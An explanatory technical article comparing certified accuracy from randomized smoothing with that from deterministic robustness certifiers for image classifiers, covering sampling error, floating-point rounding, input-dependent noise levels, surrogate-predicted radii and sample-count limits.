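# Comparing certified accuracy between randomized smoothing and deterministic robustness certifiers

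## What certified accuracy is and how each kind of certifier computes it

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly and is mathematically guaranteed to keep labeling correctly under any perturbation up to a stated size. Researchers use it mostly to measure how well neural networks that classify images withstand small, deliberate changes to their inputs. Deterministic certifiers derive the guarantee from the network's weights. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an input, counts the labels that the network gives them, and uses the counts to derive a guarantee that holds with high probability.

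### Perturbations, radii and the curve

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, often too small for a person to notice, that makes a classifier return a wrong label. Attack programs search for such changes, but a failed search does not show that the input is safe, because the attack may have been too weak. Many defences that withstood the known attacks were later broken by stronger ones. A certificate for an input rules out every adversarial perturbation up to a given size.

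The size of a perturbation is measured with a norm. The ℓ2 norm is the perturbation's Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The norm ball of radius r around an input x is the set of all inputs whose distance from x, in the chosen norm, is less than r. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1, and papers often give radii as fractions of 255, the brightest level in an ordinary image file. An ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or 0.14, allows a change of 36 levels to one pixel value, or about two thirds of a level to each of the 3,072 values in an image from CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small photographs in ten classes.

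The certified radius of an input is the size of perturbation, in a stated norm, within which the certifier guarantees that the prediction will not change. It can be smaller than the true distance to the nearest label change, and it does not guarantee that the prediction is correct. Brau, Piras and colleagues point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on certifiable networks, that a model that is confidently wrong at x can be certified to stay wrong nearby. Certified accuracy at radius r is therefore the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least r.

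In a test set of five images, a classifier labels four correctly, with certified radii of 0.10, 0.24, 0.32 and 0.70, and mislabels the fifth, with a certified radius of 0.50. Certified accuracy is 80% at r = 0, 60% at r = 0.2, 40% at r = 0.3, 20% at r = 0.5 and zero past r = 0.70. The fifth image never counts because its label is wrong. Raising r can only remove images from the count, so certified accuracy never rises as r grows. At r = 0, it equals the accuracy on unperturbed inputs.

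The certified accuracy curve is a lower bound on accuracy under the worst possible attack, while accuracy under an actual attack is an upper bound. Low certified accuracy is ambiguous because, as Li, Xie and Li (2020) note in their survey *SoK*, when a certifier fails on an input, either the input is vulnerable or the certifier is too loose to show that it is safe.

### The Lipschitz margin certificate

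The cheapest deterministic certificate needs one pass through the network. A classifier computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score. Its score function F is L-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm if, for all inputs x and x′, the distance between F(x) and F(x′) is at most L times the distance between x and x′. Call the gap between the highest score and the second highest the margin. Then no perturbation smaller than

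margin / (√2 · L)

can change the label, as Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama proved in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018).

Suppose a network with L = 1 gives an image of a cat a score of 0.81 for "cat" and 0.47 for "dog", with everything else lower. The margin is 0.34, and the certified radius is 0.34/√2 = 0.24. The margin is divided by √2 because a perturbation can change both scores at once. A perturbation of length 0.24 moves the vector of scores by at most 0.24, and in the worst case this lowers "cat" by 0.17 and raises "dog" by 0.17, which brings both to 0.64. The image counts towards certified accuracy at 36/255 (0.14) but not at 72/255 (0.28). With L = 2 and the same scores, the radius would halve to 0.12, and the image would no longer count at 36/255 either.

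A large margin alone does not make a network robust. Brau and colleagues plotted the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for two networks. An ordinary ResNet-56, a common image classifier, had a margin of 10.2, but it fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network had a margin of only 0.34 on the same image but certified a radius of about 0.24.

Finding an L that is both valid and small is difficult. For layers applied one after another, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is always a valid bound, but for ordinary networks it is usually very loose. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that, on a network trained without Lipschitz control, their layer-by-layer bound was about 40 times the network's actual constant, which makes the certified radii about 40 times too small. Designers of Lipschitz networks therefore keep every layer's constant at or below 1 by construction,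 often with orthogonal matrices, which preserve length exactly. For example, the 256-million-parameter version of the network in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), trained on CIFAR-10 without extra data, has a clean accuracy of 85.0% and certified accuracies of 73.2% at 36/255, 58.8% at 72/255 and 43.3% at 108/255.

### Bound propagation

Bound propagation needs no built-in Lipschitz constant, and researchers apply it most often to ℓ∞ balls. The certifier works layer by layer, bounding the values each neuron can take over the whole ball of allowed inputs, and ends with a lower bound on the margin over that ball. A bound above zero proves that the label cannot change. Otherwise, the true minimum may still be positive, so the answer is "unknown" until someone refines the bound or finds a counterexample, as Zhou, Chavez and colleagues explain in *Clip-and-Verify* (2025).

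A contrived example shows why a certifier's lower bound can fall below the true margin. Let a single input x range from −1 to 1, and let two separate neurons each compute ReLU(x), the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The margin is the first neuron minus the second, plus 0.6, so its true value is always 0.6. Interval bound propagation, the simplest method, keeps only each neuron's range, here 0 to 1. Its lower bound therefore includes the case where the first neuron is 0 and the second is 1, which gives −0.4, and the result is "unknown". Linear bound propagation keeps each neuron's relation to x. It bounds ReLU(x) from below by a line s·x, with any slope s from 0 to 1, and from above by the line (x + 1)/2. The margin is then at least (s − ½)x + 0.1. With s = 0 or s = 1 the worst case is again −0.4, but with s = ½ it is 0.1, which proves that the margin is positive. α-CROWN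 tunes such slopes by gradient descent. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes α-CROWN's bounds as the tightest among verifiers that use no further search, and interval propagation as the fastest and loosest method.

The further search is branch-and-bound. In the example, splitting the range at x = 0 leaves two halves on which both neurons are exactly linear, and the bound becomes 0.6 on each. In general, the verifier keeps splitting until it has certified every piece or found a counterexample in one (*Closing the Loop*, 2026).

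A deterministic certifier is sound if it never certifies an input that has an adversarial perturbation inside the ball. It is also complete if it fails to certify only when such a perturbation exists. Interval and linear bounds are sound but incomplete. Adding branch-and-bound can make them complete, but it increases running time. Complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and the running time of every known method can grow very rapidly with network size, so users set a time limit. Even a complete verifier therefore returns "unknown" if it runs out of time. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN won that year's edition of the field's annual contest using bound propagation and branch-and-bound. A proof or a valid counterexample earned 10 points, a timeout or "unknown" earned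 none, and a wrong answer lost 150.

How loose the bounds are also depends on how the network was trained. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, found that interval bounds, which can be very loose on general networks, become tight on networks trained to keep them tight. Certified accuracy computed this way therefore depends on both the network and the verifier.

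The Lipschitz margin formula returns a radius for each image, so one pass over the test set gives the whole curve. A bound-propagation verifier takes a radius as input and checks only that radius, so each pass gives one point on the curve. To trace the rest, the user has to repeat the pass at many radii or approximate each image's radius by bisection.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing builds a smoothed classifier g from any base classifier f, without analyzing the network's weights. The output g(x) is the class that f returns most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added independently to every value of x. The certificate applies to g, but f may remain as fragile as before.

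Write p_A for the probability that f returns the most common class under noise, and p_B for the probability of the runner-up. Earlier work had proved weaker guarantees for this construction. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g keeps its prediction within an ℓ2 radius of

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It turns a probability of 0.5 into 0, 0.9 into 1.28 and 0.99 into 2.33. Since p_B can be at most 1 − p_A, the radius is always at least σΦ⁻¹(p_A), and this shorter formula is the one in general use.

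The guarantee holds because the radius is derived from the worst case. Among all base classifiers with the same p_A at x, the class's probability under noise falls fastest for the one with a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the direction x moves. For that classifier, moving x a distance d lowers Φ⁻¹ of the class's probability by exactly d/σ, so the probability stays above one half until d reaches σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

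Smoothing is therefore related to the Lipschitz certificate. Brau and colleagues show that, for any base classifier, Φ⁻¹ of a smoothed probability is a (1/σ)-Lipschitz function of the input, so the certified radius is again a height divided by a maximum slope. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no method can certify a larger ball from p_A and p_B alone. A particular smoothed classifier may still be robust at much larger radii, because its base classifier need not be the worst case for those probabilities.

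The probability p_A itself is out of reach. For a neural network nobody can compute it exactly, so the certifier has to estimate it. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues, named CERTIFY, does so in four steps, here with their usual settings:

1. Draw 100 noisy copies of the input, run them through the base classifier, and take the most common class as a guess at the top class.
2. Draw 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often the base classifier returns the guessed class.
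3. Compute from that count a lower bound on p_A that is wrong with probability at most α = 0.001, and take one minus this bound as the upper bound on the runner-up.
4. If the lower bound is above ½, return the guessed class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(lower bound). If it is ½ or less, abstain, which means returning neither a class nor a radius.

Step 2 uses a fresh batch because the class that came first in a sample tends to be overrepresented in it, so a bound computed from the same copies would tend to be too high. Step 3 uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the value of p_A at which the probability of a count at least as high as the observed one is exactly α.

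Suppose the procedure is run on one image with σ = 0.25. The base classifier labels 91 of the first 100 copies "cat", so "cat" is the guess. It then labels 90,000 of the next 100,000 copies "cat". The observed share is 0.900, and its lower bound is 0.897. Φ⁻¹(0.897) is 1.265, so the certified radius is 0.25 × 1.265 = 0.316. If "cat" is the right label, the image counts towards certified accuracy at r = 0.25 but not at r = 0.5. The same numbers illustrate the slope argument. A perturbation of length 0.1 lowers 1.265 by at most 0.1/0.25 = 0.4, to 0.865, so "cat" still has a probability of at least about 0.81.

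Estimating p_A from samples makes this radius only slightly smaller, since the exact value p_A = 0.900 would give 0.320. Assigning all the remaining probability to the runner-up can reduce the radius more. If the other 10% were split evenly between "dog" and "fox", p_B would be 0.05 and the fuller formula would give 0.366. Cohen and colleagues accepted this reduction because in their experiments the remaining probability tended to go to a single class.

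For an ambiguous image, suppose 50,400 of the 100,000 copies come back as "cat". That is a majority, but the lower bound is 0.499, and CERTIFY abstains. A wrong guess in step 1 usually ends the same way, since a class that is not the most common one can hardly show a convincing majority in step 2. (A cheaper companion procedure, PREDICT, returns a class without a radius.)

### Two curves on one plot

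Cohen and colleagues called the result of running CERTIFY over a test set "approximate" certified accuracy, because each certificate has a small chance of being false. They also stated this in the caption of a plot comparing it with the certified accuracy of an earlier deterministic method. Later tables and plots sometimes omit the label, and sampling error is only one of the differences between the two kinds of certified accuracy. The table compares the certified accuracy, in per cent, of Cohen and colleagues' smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier with σ = 0.25 and the Lipschitz network from Hu and colleagues, at the ℓ2 radii reported in each paper.

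| Classifier | 0 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed, σ = 0.25 (Cohen and colleagues) | 77 | – | 61 | – | – | 42 | 25 | 0 |
| Lipschitz network (Hu and colleagues) | 85.0 | 73.2 | – | 58.8 | 43.3 | – | – | – |

The curves cross near radius 0.28 if their points are joined by straight lines. The Lipschitz network has higher certified accuracy below that radius, and the smoothed classifier has higher certified accuracy above it. However, zero is the only radius that both papers report. The smoothed classifier's 77% at zero leaves out images on which CERTIFY abstained, whereas the Lipschitz network never abstains. The smoothed classifier's accuracy is 0 at radius 1.00 because σ and the number of samples limit the radius that can be certified for any image. The two networks are also seven years apart, and training methods improved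 in that time.

The choice of certifier affects certified accuracy even when the network is fixed. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) applied both kinds of certificate to one Lipschitz network that labels every pixel of an image. Smoothing, the probabilistic method, certified more than the deterministic Lipschitz bound only when it used over 1,000 noisy copies per image. To tell which of two classifiers is harder to fool, one first has to know how much of the gap between their certified accuracy curves comes from choices such as the certifier and the number of noisy copies.

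## What one certified test input claims under each method

A correctly labeled image with a large enough certified radius adds one to the count, whichever certifier computed the radius. Lipschitz and bound-propagation certificates both cover the network that the user runs. If the user perturbs the image by less than the certified radius and runs the network again, the label stays the same, barring rounding errors.

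A smoothing certificate covers the smoothed classifier g, whose label a user can only estimate from a finite number of noisy copies of the input. Cohen and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − α over its noise draws, their CERTIFY algorithm either abstains or returns a class and a radius around the input within which g always predicts that class.

The difference between g and its estimate matters most near the edge of the certified ball. The cat image, with σ = 0.25, has a lower bound of 0.897 on p_A and a certified radius of 0.316. A perturbation of length 0.30 can lower the probability of "cat" to Φ(1.265 − 0.30/0.25) = 0.526, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The certificate holds because g still returns "cat". But if all the other noisy copies are classified as "dog", a plain majority vote over 100 copies returns "dog" about 27% of the time. With 100,000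 copies it practically never does. PREDICT guards against such errors by abstaining when the vote is close, but an attacker can force it to abstain by making votes close.

Either kind of certificate can hold for a wrong label. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that an image can therefore be certified even after an attack. If an attacker has altered a cat image so that the classifier returns "dog", the classifier may certify "dog" around the altered image, and the smallest further change that alters the label may turn it back to "cat". Certified accuracy avoids this problem only because researchers start from unaltered test images and know their labels.

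### False certificates in a test set

The failure probability α applies to one input, but a table entry summarizes m test images. If CERTIFY labels Y of them correctly with a radius of at least r, the approximate certified accuracy is Y/m. An image counts as good if g actually returns the right label throughout the ball of radius r around it, and bad otherwise. Y/m approximates the share of good images.

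A bad image receives a false certificate with probability at most α. The expected number of false certificates is therefore at most α times the number of bad images, which is at most αm for a test set of m images. With α = 0.001 and 10,000 images, the expected number is at most 10, or 0.1 percentage points of certified accuracy.

The actual number is usually smaller. At r = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier with σ = 0.25 has a certified accuracy of 61%, which leaves about 3,900 images that can be bad, and so about four expected false certificates at most. The expected number is that high only if every bad image is a borderline case. A radius of 0.25 requires p_A to be at least Φ(1) = 0.841. With 100,000 noisy copies, the chance of a false certificate is close to 0.001 for an image with p_A just below 0.841, but below one in a trillion for an image with p_A = 0.836, which supports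 a radius of 0.245. Sampling error alone therefore almost never overstates this radius by even 0.005.

None of this guarantees that every certificate in the table is true. At α = 0.001 with 10,000 images, the probability that at least one certificate is false can exceed 99.9% in the worst case. A researcher who wants 99.9% confidence that all 10,000 are true can set α to 0.001/10,000, or 10⁻⁷, which makes the radii somewhat smaller.

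A weaker but more useful guarantee concerns the table entry. Cohen and colleagues' Theorem 6 turns approximate certified accuracy into a lower bound on the share of good images. The proof splits Y into good and bad images and applies Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent random variables is likely to exceed its expected value. With probability at least 1 − ρ, where the user chooses ρ,

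share of good images ≥ [Y/m − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m)] / (1 − α).

Inside the brackets, α is the largest expected share of false certificates, and the next two terms allow for bad luck. Dividing by 1 − α gives a little back, because a good image cannot produce a false certificate at this radius. With α = ρ = 0.001, the bracket subtracts the following amounts, in percentage points:

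| Test images | α | Square-root term | Last term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 1.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.24 |

Cohen and colleagues tested 500 images from ImageNet, a benchmark of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and reported 49% certified accuracy at r = 0.5. The theorem gives a lower bound of 48.0% for this result. For the 61% they reported on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the lower bound is 60.8%.

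Cohen and colleagues applied the correction to 500 ImageNet images with the same α and ρ and called the difference negligible, since the two curves almost overlapped on their plot. That is fair when two methods differ by 10 points, but less so when they differ by one point on 500 images, because the deterministic figure needs no such correction. Part of the 1.09 points comes from looseness in the inequality, which allows for 5.4 false certificates among 500 images, while an exact binomial calculation allows four, or 0.8 points. For 10,000 images the exact calculation allows 21, or 0.21 points, which nearly matches the theorem. The bound holds for one radius at a time, so a researcher who wants it to hold at seven radii at once has to divide ρ by seven.

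### Rounding errors in smoothing

The failure probability α covers only the chance of unrepresentative noise samples. The proof also assumes that the computer adds true Gaussian noise to real numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision and round each sum. Voráček and Hein (2023) showed in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* that this rounding can make a smoothing certificate badly wrong.

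Voráček and Hein's simplest example has a single input value x. The base classifier computes (x − a) + a, with a = 210/255, and returns class 1 if the result equals x and class 0 otherwise. In exact arithmetic the two are always equal, so the classifier would return class 1 everywhere and any certified radius would be correct. In floating-point arithmetic, the rounding in each noisy copy depends on the input to which the noise was added. The two values are equal for practically all noisy copies of a, but for only 46% of the noisy copies of 0. With σ = 0.5, 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, the standard procedure certifies class 1 within a radius of 1.26 around a. This certificate is false, because 0 lies 0.82 away and the majority vote there is class 0. They used a simple confidence bound to keep the example short, and the usual Clopper–Pearson bound certifies a larger false radius of 1.9.

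The same trick works on images. Voráček and Hein built a classifier with 100% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, which they sorted into two classes. Every image has an adversarial example within a distance of 1, so all 1,000 certificates are false. At α = 0.001, one would expect at most one false certificate. Voráček and Hein warn that a company that knew the test images in advance could use such a classifier to pass a robustness test.

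Smoothing works because a noisy copy of one image could also have come from a neighboring image, so the votes for one carry information about the other. Rounding can destroy this overlap. For many pixel values, Voráček and Hein found a slightly different value such that at least 1% of the noisy copies of one value could not have come from the other. If half of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image are changed this way, the chance that a noisy copy of one image could have come from the other is at most 0.99¹⁵³⁶, or about 2 in 10 million.

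Their repair rounds each noisy image to a fixed grid of pixel levels before the base classifier sees it. The program draws these rounded values directly, using random integers and thresholds computed in advance with enough precision to bound the error. The only remaining assumption is a fair source of random bits. In the example with a single input value, the repaired procedure certifies a radius of 0.6, which no longer contradicts the vote at 0 because it is less than 0.82.

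For ordinary networks, the repair hardly changes the results. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, a ResNet-110 with σ = 0.25 had a certified accuracy of 60.0% at r = 0.5 with the repair and 60.2% without it. Across all the noise levels and radii Voráček and Hein tabulated for these networks, the repair changed certified accuracy by at most 0.4 points. This suggests that rounding has not inflated published smoothing results much, though an untested network could still have the problem.

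The repair adds almost no time if the program draws one set of noise and reuses it for every image. It then takes 9.87 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 9.82 for the standard procedure. Drawing fresh noise for each image raises the time to 31.70 seconds. With reuse, each certificate is still valid with probability 1 − α, and the expected number of false certificates does not change. But one unlucky set of noise can produce false certificates for many images at once, so the correction in Theorem 6, which requires independent failures, no longer applies. Setting α to 10⁻⁷ for 10,000 images still works because that guarantee does not depend on independence.

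### Rounding errors in deterministic certifiers

Deterministic certifiers have no sampling error, but rounding can make their certificates false too. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) attacked two verifiers on small networks trained on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits. They moved each image in tiny steps towards the decision boundary until the label changed, measured the length of that perturbation, and asked the verifier to certify the image against perturbations up to exactly that length. With exact arithmetic, a sound verifier would always refuse. β-CROWN, which handles the branch-and-bound part of α,β-CROWN, certified 53 of 2,078 images. A verifier that uses mixed-integer programming certified 1,531 of 9,671 images (15.8%) on a normally trained network.

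These rates probably overstate the problem. Jin and colleagues measured the perturbations' lengths in floating-point arithmetic too, and this can round a length down, so some of the perturbations may lie just outside the certified ball. They devised a stricter test that uses a guaranteed upper bound on the length, but ran it only on linear classifiers. For those trained on MNIST, the highest success rate was 23.24% under the looser test and 0.16% under the stricter one.

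The effect on certified accuracy is smaller still. In one of Jin and colleagues' MNIST examples, the error in the radius was in the 13th decimal place. That changes the certified accuracy at radius 36/255 only if an image's radius matches 36/255 to about 12 decimal places. But on a linear classifier with deliberately extreme values, the rounding error in the radius reached about 1,000, so subtracting a small fixed safety margin from every radius is not a general solution. Jin and colleagues propose rounded interval arithmetic, which replaces every number with an interval, rounds its ends outward, and reports the lower end of the final radius. On random linear classifiers, this cut the attack's success rate to zero.

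Certifiers differ in whether they account for rounding. Jin and colleagues write that the implementations they attacked assume exact real numbers. Voráček and Hein write that developers of bound-propagation verifiers often include rounding in their bounds, citing a 2019 verifier by Singh and colleagues. For Lipschitz networks in single precision, Voráček and Hein expect rounding errors of about 10⁻⁸ per layer, and they expect the layers not to magnify these errors much because their Lipschitz constants are small. A program could track the errors during the forward pass and subtract them from the margin.

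Jin and colleagues also report a success rate of up to 21.11% against smoothing certificates on MNIST at α = 0.001. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce this result and give a good reason to doubt it. The attack apparently made many attempts per image and counted as a success whenever a majority vote over noisy copies was wrong, without using a confidence interval. Near the edge of a certified ball, such a vote can be wrong by chance even though the certificate is true, as happens with the vote over 100 copies of the cat image at a distance of 0.30.

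### Noise levels chosen for each input

Some published smoothing radii are not valid certificates even in exact arithmetic and with unlimited samples. The formula σΦ⁻¹(p_A) assumes that g uses the same σ at x and at every point around x. Several researchers kept the formula but let σ depend on the input, because images near a decision boundary suit a smaller σ than images far from one. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) showed that the resulting radii have no formal guarantee.

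The formula can fail when σ varies by input, as an example on CIFAR-10 shows. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 0.5 × √3072 = 27.7, which varies by only about 0.35 from draw to draw. Suppose the base classifier returns "dog" for any noisy copy within 26.6 of a certain cat image, and "cat" for anything farther away. At the cat image, with σ = 0.5, only about 0.1% of the noisy copies fall within 26.6, so p_A is 0.999 and the formula gives a radius of about 1.5. Now suppose the rule for choosing σ gives 0.47 at an input right next to the cat image. The noise there is shorter, and about 95% of the copies fall within 26.6, so the smoothed label changes to "dog" well inside the supposed radius of 1.5.

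This contrived classifier matters because a smoothing certificate has to hold for every base classifier with the same p_A. Súkeník and colleagues derived limits on how much σ may vary. For CIFAR-10 images with p_A = 0.999, no certificate can include a point whose σ is below 95.3% of the σ at the center, however close that point is. For ImageNet-sized images, the limit is 99.4%. At a useful distance from the center, σ has to stay even closer to its central value. Súkeník and colleagues also developed a method that gives valid radii when σ changes slowly enough. Without such a correction, certified accuracy computed with a different σ for each input should not be tabulated with the other results. Using a smaller α does not fix this problem.

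### Radii predicted by a second network

Drawing 100,000 noisy copies per image is slow, so some researchers train a second network, a surrogate, to predict the outcome. Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta (2024), in *Accelerated Smoothing*, trained surrogates to predict from a clean CIFAR-10 image what share of its noisy copies the base classifier would assign to each class. They multiplied the predicted shares by 100,000, put the result through the Clopper–Pearson formula as if it were a real count, and reported the resulting radii as certified. They drew only 100 noisy copies per image, to check the top class. This cut the time per image from about 11.5 seconds to about 0.02.

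The Clopper–Pearson bound is wrong with probability at most α because the count comes from random draws. A predicted count involves no draws, so α no longer describes a probability of error. Bhardwaj and colleagues compared predicted radii with sampled ones for σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.50, counting only images on which both radii exceeded 0.25. The predicted radius was too large for 18.7% to 22.9% of the whole test set, depending on σ and the surrogate. On those images, it exceeded the sampled radius by 27% to 37% on average.

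They note that a predicted radius can exceed the sampled radius without exceeding the true one, because the sampled radius is a lower bound. But sampling explains very little of the difference. With σ = 0.25, the images with overestimated radii had an average sampled radius of about 0.53. At that radius, using a lower bound from 100,000 copies instead of the exact p_A lowers the radius by about 0.008, while the average overestimate was 0.12 to 0.14. So on most of these images, the predicted radius was probably larger than the true one. This happened for about one image in five, whereas α = 0.001 would allow one in a thousand.

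These errors are hard to see in the certified accuracies because the surrogates underestimated the radius on even more images, and the two kinds of error partly cancel. At σ = 0.50 and r = 1, the smallest surrogate's reported certified accuracy was 22.1%, against 21.9% with real sampling. The surrogate's figure is still a prediction of certified accuracy, not a lower bound.

*RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) adds a correction that restores a different kind of guarantee. It runs real sampling on a separate set of calibration images, measures how far the surrogate's top-class probability exceeds the sampled lower bound on each, and chooses an offset δ large enough to cover a preset share of these excesses. For a new image, it subtracts δ from the surrogate's probability before computing the radius.

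A corrected surrogate's failure probability is an average over images, so the surrogate can be wrong on a particular image every time, as long as such images are rare enough. CERTIFY has at most a 0.1% chance of error on any given image, however unusual. The surrogate's guarantee also requires new images to come from the same distribution as the calibration images, and an attacker or a change of camera could violate this requirement.

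The failure level matters too. In their main comparison, Park and colleagues set it to 25% for every method, including standard smoothing, although they also tested the surrogate at levels down to 1%. At 25%, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at r = 0 was 70.88% for standard smoothing with 10,000 noisy copies and 70.26% for the corrected surrogate. These figures are weaker than the usual ones. With α = 0.25, ρ = 0.001 and 10,000 test images, Theorem 6 converts the 70.88% for standard smoothing into a lower bound of 59.0%. It gives no bound for the surrogate, whose errors are not independent because every image shares the same δ.

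## Sample count and confidence level

A randomized smoothing certificate depends on the sample count n (usually 100,000 noisy copies per image) and the failure probability α (usually 0.001), settings that deterministic certifiers do not have. Both affect the smoothed classifier's certified accuracy without changing the classifier itself. At some radii, certified accuracy can be large or zero depending only on the sample count.

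### The bound for one image

If the noisy copies are independent, the number that the base classifier labels "cat" follows a binomial distribution with n trials and success probability p_A. For 90 "cat" votes out of 100, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound at α = 0.001 is 0.775. If p_A were 0.775, the probability of 90 or more "cat" votes would be only 0.001. In general, the bound exceeds the true p_A only for the highest counts, which together have probability at most α. The guarantee therefore holds at any sample size, but for the same share of "cat" votes, a smaller sample gives a smaller bound.

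The table applies the bound to the cat image from the earlier examples, with σ = 0.25 and 90% of the votes for "cat" at every sample count.

| Noisy copies | "Cat" votes | Lower bound on p_A | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 0.775 | 0.189 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 0.867 | 0.279 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 0.890 | 0.307 |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 0.897 | 0.316 |
| Exact value known | – | 0.900 | 0.320 |

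The image counts towards certified accuracy at r = 0.25 with 1,000 copies but not with 100, and it needs 10,000 to count at r = 0.30. Unless the sample is small or the observed share p is close to 1, the bound is about z_α√(p(1 − p)/n) below p, where z_α is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α (3.09 for α = 0.001). Taking ten times as many copies therefore shrinks the gap by a factor of about 3.2. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 copies adds only 0.009 to this image's radius.

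### The largest radius that a sample can certify

For images on which nearly all the noisy copies agree, the sample count matters much more. The best possible outcome is a unanimous vote. If the top class has probability p, all n copies agree with probability pⁿ, so the Clopper–Pearson bound is the p that solves pⁿ = α, which is α^(1/n). The largest radius that CERTIFY can return is therefore

σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

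After a unanimous vote, α^(1/n) is the highest lower bound on p_A that any formula based on the vote counts alone can return while keeping the probability of a false bound at or below α. If a formula returned a higher value b, an image with p_A just below b would receive a unanimous vote, and so a false bound, with probability close to bⁿ, which is greater than α.

The table gives this cap for α = 0.001, first as a multiple of σ and then for the four noise levels in Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments.

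| Noisy copies | Cap | σ = 0.12 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.50 | σ = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 0.30 | 0.62 | 1.23 | 2.46 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 0.38 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 3.20 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 0.46 | 0.95 | 1.91 | 3.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 0.52 | 1.09 | 2.17 | 4.35 |

The cap explains why certified accuracy drops abruptly to zero in Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results. With σ = 0.25, the cap is 0.95, and certified accuracy falls from 25% at r = 0.75 to 0% at r = 1.0. With σ = 0.12, the cap is 0.46, and certified accuracy falls from 60% at r = 0.25 to 0% at r = 0.5. Even a base classifier that returned the same class for every input would score zero at r = 1.0 with these settings. Cohen and colleagues point out this limit, and their plots show each curve sloping down gradually and then falling straight to zero.

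With 100,000 copies, σ = 0.50 cannot certify any radius above 1.91, but one of their summary tables lists it as the best noise level on ImageNet at r = 2.0, with 19% certified accuracy and 57% clean accuracy. The full results show that the 19% belongs to the classifier with σ = 1.00, whose clean accuracy is 44%.

The largest radius that can be certified grows very slowly with the number of noisy copies. A radius of 3σ needs at least 5,100 copies, 4σ needs 218,000 and 5σ needs 24 million. Cohen and colleagues estimate that 4σ needs about 100,000, but that many copies reach only 3.81σ. Increasing σ raises the maximum radius in proportion, but it also lowers accuracy at small radii.

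Deterministic certifiers have no such limit. The Lipschitz margin formula gives whatever radius the margin supports, so a Lipschitz network's certified accuracy reaches zero only when no image has a large enough margin. A smoothed classifier's certified accuracy is zero at every radius beyond its cap, so the deterministic method wins there by default. That zero is best read as a missing value, because a larger sample might have certified some of the images.

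### Why the sample count matters more than α

For large n, α^(1/n) is close to 1 − ln(1/α)/n, so its distance from 1 is inversely proportional to n but depends on α only through its logarithm. Lowering α from 0.001 to 10⁻⁷, which gives 99.9% confidence in all 10,000 certificates of a test set, raises ln(1/α) from 6.9 to 16.1. This lowers the cap from 3.81σ to 3.60σ, as much as reducing n from 100,000 to 43,000 would, and the cat image's radius falls from 0.316 to 0.313. Reducing n from 100,000 to 1,000 instead lowers the cap to 2.46σ and the cat's radius to 0.279. A researcher can therefore make smoothing certificates nearly as certain as deterministic ones with little loss of radius.

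Cohen and colleagues plotted how n and α affect certified accuracy for an ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25. Varying α hardly changed certified accuracy. For n, they projected the results by assuming that every class would keep the same share of the votes, rather than drawing new samples of each size.

The assumption that a unanimous vote would stay unanimous in a larger sample is too generous. If one in 100,000 noisy copies of an image gets a different label on average, a sample of 100,000 copies still has a 37% chance of being unanimous. Projecting that unanimous vote to a million copies would give a radius of 1.09 at σ = 0.25, but a real sample of a million would contain about ten dissenting votes and give a radius of about 1.02.

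*Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (Seferis, Kollias and Cheng, 2024) derives a rule of thumb that using n copies instead of an unlimited sample lowers certified accuracy at a given radius by at most about z_α/√n. Under a normal approximation, the lower bound is at most z_α/(2√n) below p_A, so only images whose p_A exceeds the required value by less than this can lose certification. If p_A is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 across the test images, a range of that width contains a share z_α/√n of them. For α = 0.001, the limit is 31 percentage points with 100 copies, 9.8 with 1,000, 3.1 with 10,000 and 1.0 with 100,000.

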